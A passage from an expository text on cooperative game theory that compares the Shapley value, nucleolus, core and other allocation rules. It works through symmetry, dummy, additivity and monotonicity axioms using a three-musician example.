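The symmetry axiom applies only to exact ties. If musician 2 could earn $801 with musician 1 while musician 3 could earn $800, the axiom would no longer prevent a rule from giving musician 3 everything and musician 2 nothing. Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, extended the idea to cover such cases. Player i is at least as desirable as player j if

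v(S with i) ≥ v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither.

Player i is at least as desirable as player j if any coalition containing neither would do at least as well by adding i as by adding j. Two players are symmetric exactly when each is at least as desirable as the other. If only i is at least as desirable as j, then i is strictly more desirable. Being at least as desirable is a transitive relation, by the same argument as for symmetric players with ≥ in place of each equals sign. In the original musicians' game, musician 1 is strictly more desirable than musician 2, since musicians 2 and 3 together earn $200 less than musicians 1 and 3. Musician 2 is strictly more desirable than musician 3, since musicians 1 and 3 together earn $200 less than musicians 1 and 2.

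A natural requirement is that a more desirable player should never receive less. Equal division meets it, because everyone receives the same. De Clippel and Rozen use a stricter condition, under which a more desirable player must receive more, and equal division fails it. Maschler and Peleg note that the Shapley value always pays a strictly more desirable player more. The reason is clear from the difference between two players' Shapley values, which is the sum, over all coalitions S containing neither i nor j, of

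[s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)].

All the weights are positive, so the difference is zero for symmetric players and positive if i is strictly more desirable. For three players both weights are 1/2. Musician 1 therefore receives $100 more than musician 2, half the difference between $600 and $400, which matches their Shapley values of $400 and $300.

Other solutions respect the ranking only weakly. The kernel, the subject of Maschler and Peleg's paper, is a set of payoffs at which the bargaining positions of every two players balance. It never gives a more desirable player less than a less desirable one, but it may give both the same. Suppose player 1 can earn 1 with either player 2 or player 3, all three together can earn 3, and every other coalition earns 0. Player 1 is strictly more desirable than the others, but the kernel gives all three players the same payoff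 of 1. The Shapley value gives 4/3 to player 1 and 5/6 to each of the others.

In a weighted vote, a player with more votes is at least as desirable as a player with fewer, so any two players can be ranked. Extra votes do not always make a player strictly more desirable, as the example of B and C showed. Maschler and Peleg prove that averaging the votes within each class of interchangeable players gives them equal votes without changing which coalitions win. In the example, B and C would have 25 votes each. A would still win with either of them, and B and C together would still lose with 50.

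Outside weighted voting, two players may be impossible to rank. On the ring of four, player 2 is the better partner for player 3, but player 1 is the better partner for player 4, so neither is at least as desirable as the other. Even the strict desirability condition therefore allows players 1 and 3 to take everything.

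## What the two axioms and efficiency settle, and where they stop

Symmetry and efficiency don't determine the split between the two pairs of opposite players on the ring of four, but in a unanimity game the two axioms and efficiency determine every payoff. Suppose a safe holds c dollars and opens only with the keys of all the players in T. Casajus (2012) derives the payoffs in three steps in the lecture slides *Shapley*. Players outside T are null and receive 0. By efficiency, the members of T then share all c dollars. Any two members of T are symmetric, because a coalition that contains neither of them still earns nothing if only one joins. Each member therefore receives c/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T.

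All three conditions are necessary in the two-key safe example. Without the dummy axiom, players 1 and 2 could receive 40 cents each and player 3 the other 20. Without symmetry, player 1 could take the whole dollar, and without efficiency both key-holders could receive nothing.

### Counting the free numbers

The same reasoning works in any game whose non-dummy players are all symmetric to one another. Each dummy receives their own worth, and each of the m other players receives

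[v(N) − the sum of the dummies' own worths] / m.

Suppose a trio earns $900, and its singer earns $50 alone and adds $50 to any line-up. Suppose also that the two duos that include the singer earn the same fee. The singer receives $50 by the dummy-player axiom, and the other two split the remaining $850 equally by symmetry and efficiency, receiving $425 each. It makes no difference whether those two duos earn $100 or $800, as long as both earn the same.

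Most games have several classes of symmetric players. No class contains both dummies and non-dummies, because if i is a dummy and j is symmetric to i, then j adds to any coalition what i would add in j's place, which is always v(i), so j is a dummy too. We can therefore set the dummies aside and sort everyone else into k classes. Under the symmetry axiom, there are k payoffs to choose, one for each class, and efficiency determines the last once the others are chosen, so k − 1 are free. The payoffs are settled only if k is 1 or everyone is a dummy.

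| Game | Classes of non-dummy players | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with two keys | {1, 2} | 0 |
| Votes of 50, 49 and 1, quota 51 | {A}, {B, C} | 1 |
| Council of 1958, 12-vote rule | {Germany, France, Italy}, {Belgium, Netherlands} | 1 |
| Ring of four | {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 1 |
| Musicians' game | {1}, {2}, {3} | 2 |
| Ring of five | five classes of one player | 4 |

In the Council, Luxembourg must receive 0, but the split between the large and middle-sized countries is not determined. The Shapley value gives 7/30 to each large country and 3/20 to each middle-sized one, Belgium and the Netherlands. Another value could give the large countries a third each, or the middle-sized ones a half each, and everyone else nothing.

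Replacing the symmetry axiom with anonymity settles both ring games, since every player on a ring has the same position. It doesn't help with the musicians, because any relabelling that moves at least one of them changes their game.

In the game with votes of 50, 49 and 1, every allocation of the form (1 − 2t, t, t) satisfies both axioms and efficiency. The Shapley value has t = 1/6, giving A two thirds of the total. Equal division has t = 1/3, and is allowed because this game has no dummies. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project also computes the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given player left and divides that count by the total for all players. The counts are three for A and one each for B and C, so t = 1/5. Even t = 1/2 is allowed, although it gives nothing to A, without whom no motion can pass. Requiring that a more desirable player never receive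 less would rule out every t above 1/3 but still leave a range of values.

The musicians' game has no dummies and no symmetric players, so the two axioms and efficiency allow any three payoffs that add up to $900, including $900 for musician 3 and nothing for the others.

### Other rules that satisfy all three

Contrary to a common belief, the Shapley value is not the only efficient value that satisfies the dummy and symmetry axioms. A rule that assigns the Shapley value in every game except the musicians' game, where it gives musician 3 everything, also satisfies all three conditions. De Clippel and Rozen point out that symmetry and the dummy axiom apply to one game at a time, and so does efficiency. A choice made in one game therefore doesn't constrain the choice in any other, and uniqueness requires a further axiom that links games, such as additivity or marginality.

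That counterexample is contrived, but the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is a serious alternative to the Shapley value. A coalition's excess is what its members receive minus what the coalition could earn on its own. The nucleolus is chosen from the efficient allocations that give every player i at least v(i). It makes the smallest excess as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The prenucleolus is defined the same way but without the v(i) requirement, so it exists in every game. The two are the same in all the examples below.

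If the musicians receive x1, x2 and x3, the excesses of the duos are

- 100 − x3 for musicians 1 and 2
- 300 − x2 for musicians 1 and 3
- 500 − x1 for musicians 2 and 3.

These add up to zero because the payoffs add up to 900. The smallest therefore can't be above zero, and it reaches zero only if all three are zero. So the nucleolus is (500, 300, 100), which one of the two outsiders proposed. The Shapley value of (400, 300, 200) leaves musicians 1 and 2 with $700, which is $100 less than they could earn as a duo. In the 50-49-1 game, any positive t leaves A and B with less than the 1 they could win together, so the nucleolus has t = 0 and gives everything to A.

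The nucleolus is efficient by definition, and it gives symmetric players equal payoffs. Swapping the payoffs of two symmetric players only reorders the list of excesses, and only one allocation has the best list, so the two payoffs must be equal.

The nucleolus also satisfies the dummy axiom. If it overpaid the singer, giving them $60 instead of $50, every line-up would have an excess $10 lower without the singer than with them. The trio's excess would be −10, so the smallest excess would be negative, and only line-ups without the singer could have it. Moving a few cents from the singer to the others would raise the excess of all those line-ups, so the allocation could not be the nucleolus. A similar argument, with money moved to the singer instead, rules out underpayment.

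*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) shows that adding a plausible fourth axiom may not be enough to single out the Shapley value. The axiom requires that a coalition's members never gain in total when that coalition's worth falls and all other worths stay the same. Both the Shapley value and the nucleolus satisfy it.

An even simpler rule pays each dummy their own worth and splits the rest equally among the other players. It is efficient, and it satisfies the symmetry axiom because two symmetric players are either both dummies or both non-dummies. It adapts a rule by Casajus that divides everything equally among the non-null players. In the musicians' game, both rules pay $300 each.

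This rule is hard to defend. If the singer added one dollar more to the full trio, they would no longer be a dummy, and their pay would jump from $50 to $237.75, while their Shapley value would rise by only 25 cents. The rule can also pay people less than they earn alone. If a pianist earns $400 alone, a drummer earns nothing alone, and the two earn $650 together, the pianist would receive $325. But the three conditions allow both results, so anyone who objects to this rule needs another principle.

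### How far apart the rules are

The differences depend on how much the trio earns. Keep the duos' fees at $800, $600 and $400, and raise the trio's fee.

| Trio's fee | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Equal split among non-dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 400, 300, 200 | 500, 300, 100 | 300, 300, 300 |
| $1,800 | 700, 600, 500 | 700, 600, 500 | 600, 600, 600 |
| $3,000 | 1,100, 1,000, 900 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 |

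The two rules agree in the middle row, but changing any one of the duo or trio fees by a dollar would end the agreement. Dehez and Pacini (2025), in *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games*, study games in which merging coalitions never loses money and the full trio gains by cooperating. In these games, when solo players earn nothing, the two rules agree only if the three duos earn the same or if the duos' fees add up to the trio's fee. In the middle row, the duos' fees add up to $1,800, which is also the trio's fee.

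Dehez and Pacini also work out which players prefer which rule. If the duos' fees add up to more than the trio's, the strongest player does at least as well under the nucleolus and the weakest does at least as well under the Shapley value. If they add up to less, the preferences are reversed, so neither rule is more generous to weak players in general. The bottom row shows why the preferences reverse. When the trio earns $3,000, no duo could earn even a third of that, so no duo comes close to doing better by leaving, and the differences between duos don't affect the nucleolus. The Shapley value still gives musician 1 more for being the better partner.

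### Rules without linearity

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, deliberately drop linearity and study the egalitarian least core. This rule finds the efficient allocations that minimize the largest shortfall of any coalition, where a shortfall is the amount by which a coalition receives less than its worth. Among those, it picks the allocation with the smallest sum of squared payoffs. They prove that the rule treats symmetric players equally and satisfies a condition stronger than the dummy axiom, under which adding a dummy to a game leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged.

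For the musicians, this rule gives the same (500, 300, 100) as the nucleolus. When the trio earns $1,800, equal division gives every duo enough, so the rule pays each musician $600. This also shows that the rule is not additive. The $1,800 game is the sum of the musicians' game and a game in which only the full trio earns money, $900. Adding the payoffs from those two games would give $800, $600 and $400.

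Li and colleagues object to linearity because it gives many different games the same Shapley values. With three or more players, you can add a second game that leaves every Shapley value unchanged but changes the best order for recruiting the players. This is true, but any method that reduces the seven worths of a three-player game to three payoffs will lose some information, and that includes nonlinear rules. Suppose three soloists earn $500, $300 and $100, and always earn the same amounts in a group. All three are dummies, so every rule that satisfies the dummy axiom pays them those amounts. The nucleolus and the egalitarian least core therefore give the same payoffs in this game as in the musicians' game, although the musicians earn nothing alone.

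Their other example, which is more specific to linearity, uses two four-player games. In each game, ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible order for recruiting them, judged by the total of the coalition's worths after each player joins. In the sum of the two games, the same method gives the worst possible order.

Li and colleagues tested six nonlinear rules and 11 linear ones on 12 datasets, treating the inputs of a prediction model as players and scoring each rule by how well it ranked them. A nonlinear rule scored highest on ten datasets, but on most of those ten the highest-scoring rule also drops efficiency. The egalitarian least core, the only efficient rule among the six, beat the best linear rule on only five datasets. The results are a reason to consider nonlinear rules for ranking, but they don't show how to divide money fairly.

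### The core

The core is the set of allocations in which the payoffs add up to v(N) and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S), so no coalition can do better on its own. The core is not a value, because it can contain many allocations or none.

Every allocation in the core gives a dummy player i exactly v(i). Player i must receive at least v(i), or they would do better alone. The other players must receive at least v(N without i), which equals v(N) − v(i) because i is a dummy. That leaves at most v(i) for player i.

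In the musicians' game, an allocation is in the core only if the three duos receive at least $800, $600 and $400. These amounts total $1,800 and count each musician twice, so the trio's fee must be at least $900. The fee is exactly $900, so (500, 300, 100) is the only allocation in the core. At $899 the core would be empty, although the nucleolus would still exist. Whenever the core is not empty, it contains the nucleolus. The Shapley value may lie outside the core, and a condition of Dehez and Pacini implies that, for these duos, it is in the core only if the trio earns at least $1,050.

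De Clippel and Rozen argue that an allocation outside the core robs some people of what they deserve. This is convincing if a coalition has a right to everything it could earn by itself. In the 50-49-1 game, however, the core gives A everything. B and C can each replace the other, so neither has any bargaining power, even though A needs one of them to win. Someone who thinks B and C contribute something will prefer the Shapley value.

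Basteck and Huettner see the choice as between two kinds of protection. The nucleolus and other rules that select from the core protect against coalitions that might leave, while the Shapley value protects against some coalitions that stay and change the game to their advantage. Suppose musician 1 signs a contract to give $100 to charity whenever they perform without musician 2. Musician 1's solo worth falls to −$100, and the worth of musicians 1 and 3 together falls to $500. The trio's fee and what musician 3 adds to any group stay the same. The contract raises the combined pay of musicians 1 and 2 from $800 to about $833 under the nucleolus, at musician 3's expense, but leaves it at $700 under the Shapley value.

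Unlike the nucleolus, the core can include allocations that pay symmetric players different amounts. Suppose musicians 1 and 2 earn $60 as a duo, the trio also earns $60, and every other coalition earns nothing. Musician 3 is null and receives 0. Musicians 1 and 2 are symmetric, but the core contains every allocation (x, 60 − x, 0) with x from 0 to 60. This includes (60, 0, 0), because musician 2 earns nothing alone and can't offer musician 1 more than $60 to leave. The two axioms and efficiency allow only (30, 30, 0).

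A non-empty core contains at least one allocation that treats symmetric players equally. Suppose players 1 and 2 are symmetric and (60, 0, 0) is in the core. Then (0, 60, 0) is also in the core, because exchanging symmetric players doesn't change what any coalition can earn. Both allocations give every coalition at least what it can earn, so their average, (30, 30, 0), does too and is therefore in the core.

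## Two ways to reach a unique allocation in every game

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom allow many rules because none of them links the payoffs in different games. Shapley linked them with additivity, which requires a player's payoff in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the player's payoffs in each. Nearly thirty years later, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) instead used a form of monotonicity, which requires that a player's payoff not fall when the player's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same. Both approaches yield only the Shapley value. Shapley's also needs the null-player axiom, which in Young's follows from efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity.

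### Every game as a sum of safes

The dummy-player and symmetry axioms, together with efficiency, determine every payoff in the game d(T)u_T, in which a coalition is worth d(T) if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. The number d(T) is called the dividend of T. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each nonempty coalition T, so additivity extends the result to all games.

A coalition S can open exactly those safes whose key-holders all belong to S. Its worth must therefore equal the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, including S itself. Basteck and Huettner turn this into a recipe:

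d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(R) over all smaller coalitions R inside S.

A single player's dividend is their solo worth. From these the recipe gives the dividends of the pairs, then those of the trios, and so on up to the grand coalition. Only one number fits at each step, so every game has exactly one set of dividends. Substituting each step into the next gives a direct formula,

d(T) = the sum of (−1)^(t−s) × v(S) over all coalitions S inside T,

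where s and t are the sizes of S and T. For a trio, this means taking the trio's worth, subtracting the worths of the three duos and adding back the three solo worths.

The musicians earn nothing alone, so the duos' dividends equal their fees of 800, 600 and 400. These add up to 1,800, but the trio earns only 900, so its dividend is −900. Sharing each dividend equally among the members of its coalition gives the following payoffs.

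| Coalition | Dividend | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 and 3 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| All three | −900 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Total | 900 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The column totals are the Shapley value. Each row covers a single safe, so the three axioms other than additivity determine its payoffs. Additivity then requires each musician's payoff to be the total of their column. The same reasoning applies to any game, so at most one value can satisfy all four axioms.

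The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. We have already seen that it is efficient and pays symmetric players equally. It pays a null player zero because it averages the player's marginal contributions, which are all zero. It is additive because a player's marginal contribution in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's marginal contributions in each game, so the averages also add.

Additivity also determines the allocation in the ring of four, where the other axioms left one number undetermined. The four pairs of neighbours each have a dividend of 1. Every trio contains two of these pairs but earns only 1, so its dividend is −1, and the grand coalition's dividend is 2. Each player belongs to two of the pairs and three of the trios, and so receives 1 from the pairs, −1 from the trios and 1/2 from the grand coalition. These sum to 1/2, the payoff that anonymity required.

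Games can also be built from blocks other than safes. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) describes games in which one coalition T earns 1 and every other coalition earns nothing. Every game is a sum of these, each multiplied by the worth of its T, but they don't help prove uniqueness. Unless T is the grand coalition, no player is a dummy, because each member of T raises the worth from 0 to 1 by completing T, and each outsider lowers it back to 0 by joining. The members are symmetric with one another, as are the outsiders, so the two axioms and efficiency don't determine how much each group receives.

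### The negative dividend

The axioms apply to a safe containing −$900 as they do to any other game. If three people together incur a loss of $900 that no smaller group would incur, they are symmetric, so by efficiency each bears $300. In the musicians' game, the negative dividend corrects for counting all three duos' fees when the three musicians can't play as three duos at once.

A real difficulty arises only if we refuse to consider games in which merging coalitions loses money. Games without such losses are called superadditive. According to Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's original theorem covers superadditive games, and a game in which the trio earns −$900 is not one of them. The remedy is to move the negative term to the other side of the equation:

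the musicians' game + 900u_{1,2,3} = 800u_{1,2} + 600u_{1,3} + 400u_{2,3}.

Every game in this equation is superadditive. In the game on the right-hand side, the trio earns $1,800, split into payoffs of $700, $600 and $500. Each musician receives $300 in the game added on the left, so their payoffs in the musicians' game must be $400, $300 and $200. Dubey also gave a simpler proof of the theorem for all games, superadditive or not.

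### Four rules that each fail one axiom

None of the four axioms follows from the other three. For each axiom, at least one of the rules below satisfies the other three but violates it.

| Rule | Axiom it fails | Musicians' game | Safe with keys held by 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 475, 375, 275 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Marginal contributions in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 | Symmetry | 0, 800, 100 | 0, 1, 0 |
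| Equal division | Null player | 300, 300, 300 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Nucleolus | Additivity | 500, 300, 100 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The last column shows how the middle two rules fail. The fixed order gives the whole dollar to one of two interchangeable key-holders, and equal division pays a player without a key. The Banzhaf payoffs in the musicians' game add up to $1,125, which is $225 more than the fee. The nucleolus fails on the same games as the egalitarian least core. When the trio earns $1,800, the nucleolus pays $700, $600 and $500, but additivity would require $800, $600 and $400. The equal split among non-dummies would work equally well in the last row.

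Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues describe another rule that satisfies every axiom except additivity. It adapts proportional sharing to cover games like the musicians', where every player earns nothing alone. If the solo worths don't add up to zero, the rule divides v(N) in proportion to them. Otherwise it divides v(N) equally among the players who are not null, so the musicians get $300 each. But if musician 3 brings in one extra cent, alone or in any group, musician 3 becomes the only player with solo earnings and gets the full $900.01. Additivity rules this out because the extra cent is a separate game in which the other musicians are null, so it should add one cent to musician 3's share and nothing to theirs.

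### Is additivity a matter of fairness?

Basteck and Huettner call additivity a desirable technical property but think it has less normative appeal than efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Those three describe how to treat people in a given situation, and most people can decide whether they agree with them. Additivity concerns the sum of two situations, and it isn't obvious that people in the combined situation would act as if the two were separate.

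Suppose two safes each contain a dollar. Opening the first takes the keys of all three players, while opening the second takes only those of players 1 and 2. An outsider who divides up one safe at a time gives each player a third of the first dollar and gives players 1 and 2 half each of the second, so player 3 receives about 33 cents. But players 1 and 2 can secure a dollar without player 3, so they may well negotiate as a pair over the other dollar, with half going to the pair and half to player 3. The nucleolus gives this allocation, with 75 cents each for players 1 and 2 and 50 cents for player 3.

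Additivity does not apply when playing one game changes what a coalition can earn in the other, because the combined game is then not the sum of the two. Two concerts on the same evening, for example, would compete for the same audience. The objection therefore has force only as the narrower claim that payoffs should reflect bargaining positions, and that a position in one game can be useful in another.

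Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, suggests making additivity more natural by thinking of averages instead of sums. If two games are equally likely to be played, the value of the situation beforehand should be the average of their values. For a rule that pays everyone 0 when no coalition can earn anything, this condition is equivalent to additivity.

To see what happens without it, suppose a coin toss decides whether the trio plays its usual venue or a festival that pays $900 and books only the full trio. Before the toss, the duos would earn an average of $400, $300 and $200, half their usual fees, and the trio is sure of $900. The nucleolus of this averaged game is (350, 300, 250). If the musicians agree after the toss, the nucleolus pays them 500, 300 and 100 at the usual venue or 300 each at the festival, which averages 400, 300 and 200. Musician 1 would want to postpone the agreement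 until after the toss, and musician 3 would want to sign it before. Under the Shapley value, the averages are 350, 300 and 250 either way, so no musician has a reason to prefer one time over the other.

Treating a coin toss between two games as equivalent to their average requires a particular attitude to risk. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an uncertain prospect, in this case playing a certain role in a game. *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) proves that a player's utility for a game equals its Shapley value if and only if the player is neutral to both ordinary risk, the kind found in lotteries, and strategic risk, which comes from not knowing how dealings with the other players will turn out. Someone neutral to strategic risk values one of the two keys to a safe holding a dollar at 50 cents. Someone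 averse to it might prefer a certain 40 cents, and the Shapley value then overstates what the key is worth to them.

Roth's theorem is a good defence of additivity for anyone who uses the value as Shapley first did, to evaluate the prospect of playing. It doesn't help an outsider dividing money among cautious people, who has a more practical argument for additivity. A band's income may come from tickets, recordings and T-shirts, and under an additive rule each member gets the same total whether the band divides each kind of income separately or pools it all. Under any other rule, the payoffs can depend on how somebody arranged the accounts.

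### Voting games and the transfer axiom

Additivity places no restriction on a rule that measures power only in voting games. If extra support never hurts and the grand coalition always wins, the grand coalition is worth 1 in every voting game. It is therefore worth 2 in the sum of any two, so the sum is never a voting game. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) notes that, with a few exceptions, combinations of voting games are not voting games. Since additivity never applies, a rule can again treat each game separately. For example, it could give three shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes a third of the power each when the quota is 51, and use the Shapley value in every other voting game.

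Dubey confirmed that Shapley's axioms do not single out one value on these games, but they do on the larger class of simple games, where adding members can turn a winning coalition into a losing one. In this larger class, the sum of two games is sometimes also in the class. Suppose there are three players. In one game, only A and B together can win, and they lose if C joins. In another, only all three together can win. The sum of the two is the ordinary game in which A and B win with or without C.

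For the smaller class, Dubey replaced additivity with a condition now known as the transfer axiom. From two voting games v and w, construct two more. In v ∨ w, a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of the original games. In v ∧ w, it wins only if it wins in both. The transfer axiom requires

φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w),

where φ(v) is the list of payoffs in v. Every additive value satisfies it, because any coalition wins the same number of times in the first pair of games as in the second. Unlike additivity, it involves only voting games.

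The shareholders show how it works. With a quota of 51, a coalition wins if it contains A and B or A and C, so the game is u_{A,B} ∨ u_{A,C}. Only the full trio contains both pairs, so u_{A,B} ∧ u_{A,C} is the unanimity game for all three. The power of A, B and C must therefore be

(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Under the other axioms, C's share could be anything, but the transfer axiom fixes it at 1/6. The same step works in every voting game. We can split off one of the game's minimal winning coalitions and apply the axiom. The remaining games each have fewer minimal winning coalitions, so repeating the step eventually leaves only unanimity games. The resulting measure is the Shapley value restricted to voting games, which political scientists call the Shapley–Shubik index.

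The equation is hard to judge as a principle, but it has a clearer equivalent. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Dubey and two co-authors that transfer is equivalent to requiring that, when the same losing coalitions are made winning, each player's power changes by the same amount whatever game we start from. For example, lowering the shareholders' quota from 52 to 51 makes only the coalition of A and C newly winning. This raises A's and C's power by 1/6 each and lowers B's by 1/3. The changes are the same if we start from the rule that all three must agree and then let A and C win without B.

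Abe shows that transfer needs to hold only for games in which no player has a veto, provided we add an axiom called self-duality. This axiom requires each player's power to be the same whether we measure it by winning or by blocking. A coalition can block if the players outside it cannot win without it. In the shareholders' game, A alone can block, and so can B and C together. The blocking coalitions define a second voting game, called the dual. Without self-duality, the weaker version of transfer doesn't determine a unique allocation in every game. Abe's three-player example of this has the same winning coalitions as our shareholders' game. Player A has a veto there, so the weaker axiom doesn't prevent a rule from giving each player a third.

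Abe also mentions a theorem by Einy and Haimanko (2011) in which the difference between null players and dummies matters. They replaced efficiency with a condition that if one player's power rises, another's must fall. Half the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies this condition, along with transfer, symmetry and the null-player axiom, so these four axioms don't determine the total amount of power. Replacing the null-player axiom with the dummy axiom fixes the total, because a dictator must then get exactly 1. The Shapley–Shubik index is again the only index that satisfies all four axioms.

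### Starting from a single game

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity determine a unique allocation for a game even when they are applied only to its subgames and the games that result from adding and subtracting them. A subgame keeps the worths of some coalition and the groups inside it, and everyone else is a null player. An outsider who wants to divide only the musicians' fee therefore doesn't have to adopt the axioms for every conceivable game.

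For the musicians, the subgame of each duo is a safe containing that duo's fee. Subtracting all three subgames from the full game leaves the trio's safe, which contains −$900. Every row of the dividend table therefore comes from the musicians' own game and its subgames, and the uniqueness proof needs no other games. The outsider's commitment is much narrower as a result, since it covers only what this trio and its duos could earn. But the proof still adds games together, so anyone who rejects additivity because games influence each other can still object.

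### Young's monotonicity

Young's route avoids sums altogether. A value is strongly monotonic if it satisfies the following condition for every player i and every two games v and w with the same players:

if v(S with i) − v(S) ≥ w(S with i) − w(S) for every coalition S without i, then i receives at least as much in v as in w.

Strong monotonicity is easier to defend as a principle than additivity. If a player's marginal contribution rises in some coalitions and falls in none, the player's payoff should not fall. A rule without this property can reward a player for contributing less. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic value. It is strongly monotonic because it is an average of marginal contributions with positive weights.

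If your marginal contributions are the same in two games, monotonicity requires that you receive at least as much in the first as in the second, and at least as much in the second as in the first. Your payoff is therefore the same in both, so it can depend only on your own marginal contributions. This consequence is called marginality, and it is the only part of monotonicity that the uniqueness proof uses.

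The null-player axiom follows from the game in which every coalition earns 0. All players in this game are symmetric, and their payoffs add up to 0 by efficiency, so each player receives 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, all zero, and so must also receive 0.

The full dummy axiom follows in the same way. In a game where the singer earns $50 and nobody else earns anything, the other players are null and get 0, so by efficiency the singer gets $50. The singer who adds $50 to every line-up in the quartet has the same marginal contributions as in that game, and so must get $50 in the quartet too.

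### The induction

Young's proof starts from a game in which all players are symmetric and introduces differences between them one at a time. Suppose that any two of three equally good musicians earn $800 as a duo, and that all three earn $1,500 as a trio. Then suppose that the group pays $200 whenever it includes musicians 1 and 3, and another $400 whenever it includes musicians 2 and 3. The result is the musicians' game, in which the duos earn $800, $600 and $400, and the trio earns $900.

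| Charges | Duo 1 and 2 | Duo 1 and 3 | Duo 2 and 3 | Trio | Payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1,500 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Only the $200 charge | 800 | 600 | 800 | 1,300 | 400, 500, 400 |
| Only the $400 charge | 800 | 800 | 400 | 1,100 | 500, 300, 300 |
| Both | 800 | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400, 300, 200 |

With no charges, symmetry and efficiency give each musician $500. In the second row, musicians 1 and 3 incur the $200 charge whether or not musician 2 is there, so it doesn't change what musician 2 adds to any group. Musician 2 therefore still gets $500, and musicians 1 and 3, who remain symmetric, split the other $800 equally. In the third row, musician 1 keeps $500 for the same reason, and musicians 2 and 3 split the remaining $600 equally.

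The $400 charge is the unanimity term −400u_{2,3}, which does not involve musician 1. Dropping it gives the game in the second row, where musician 1 adds the same amounts as before: 0 alone, 800 to musician 2, 600 to musician 3 and 500 to both. Musician 1 must therefore receive $400, the same payoff as in that game. Dropping the $200 charge shows in the same way that musician 2 must receive $300. No term can be dropped for musician 3, who is involved in both charges, but by efficiency musician 3 must receive the remaining $200.

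Every game can be described this way. To build the symmetric game, we assign each coalition the largest dividend of any coalition of its size. The coalition's charge is that largest dividend minus its actual one. In the musicians' game, the largest dividend of a duo is 800, so the three duos have charges of 0, 200 and 400. The trio has no charge because it is the only coalition of its size.

The general proof is by induction on the number of charges. In a game with no charges, all players are symmetric and share v(N) equally. If the axioms force the Shapley value in every game with at most k charges, they also force it in any game with k + 1. For a player who is not involved in every charge, removing the charges that do not involve that player leaves their marginal contributions unchanged and gives a game with at most k charges. The player's payoff is therefore the same in both games, and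 in the new game it must be the Shapley value. The Shapley value also depends only on a player's own marginal contributions, so it is the same in both games too. The players involved in every charge are symmetric to one another, so they divide the rest of v(N) equally. The Shapley value also divides it equally, so every player's payoff is their Shapley value.

The argument fails for the nucleolus at the step where we drop a term. The nucleolus gives musician 1 $500 in the musicians' game but only about $367 in the game with the $200 charge alone, although musician 1 adds the same amount to any given group in both games. In the second game, musicians 2 and 3 could earn $800 without musician 1 instead of $400, which weakens musician 1's bargaining position. Young cites a more awkward example by Nimrod Megiddo, in which the total to be divided rises and every smaller coalition's worth stays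 the same, yet the nucleolus reduces a player's payoff.

### How the two routes are related

Hart finds it surprising that additivity follows from Young's axioms, since none of them involves adding games. The result depends on symmetry. Suppose a rule for two players gives each their solo worth, gives player 1 the first $100 of any gain from working together, and gives player 2 the rest. This rule is efficient and strongly monotonic, but it isn't additive. If two games each produce a gain of $100, player 1 gets $200 when they are settled separately but only $100 when they are settled together. Symmetry excludes this rule because it requires the players to share the gain equally when their solo worths are equal.

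Young points out at the end of the paper that the connection also runs in the other direction, because Shapley's axioms already make a player's payoff depend only on that player's marginal contributions. Suppose player i has the same marginal contributions in v and w. In the game v − w, all of i's marginal contributions are zero, so i is null and receives 0. Since v is the sum of w and v − w, additivity gives i the same amount in v as in w. This resolves Serrano's puzzle about where the marginal contributions in the formula come from, since the null-player axiom ties payoffs to marginal contributions for players who add nothing, and additivity extends that tie to all other players.

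Young regards marginality as much weaker than the null-player axiom and linearity combined, and only slightly stronger than the null-player axiom alone. The first comparison is right, but the second is harder to accept. The null-player axiom fixes the payoff only of a player who contributes nothing, while marginality requires every player's payoff to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The nucleolus satisfies the null-player axiom but not marginality.

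The two routes also differ in the games they cover. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms single out the Shapley value on the class of monotone games, where an extra player never lowers a coalition's worth, but not on strictly monotone games, where an extra player always raises it. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the null-player axiom never applies, and equal division satisfies the other three axioms. Young's axioms still single out the Shapley value there, because the induction compares a game only with versions of it that have fewer charges, and removing a charge from a strictly monotone game leaves it strictly monotone.

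### When the rest of the band loses money

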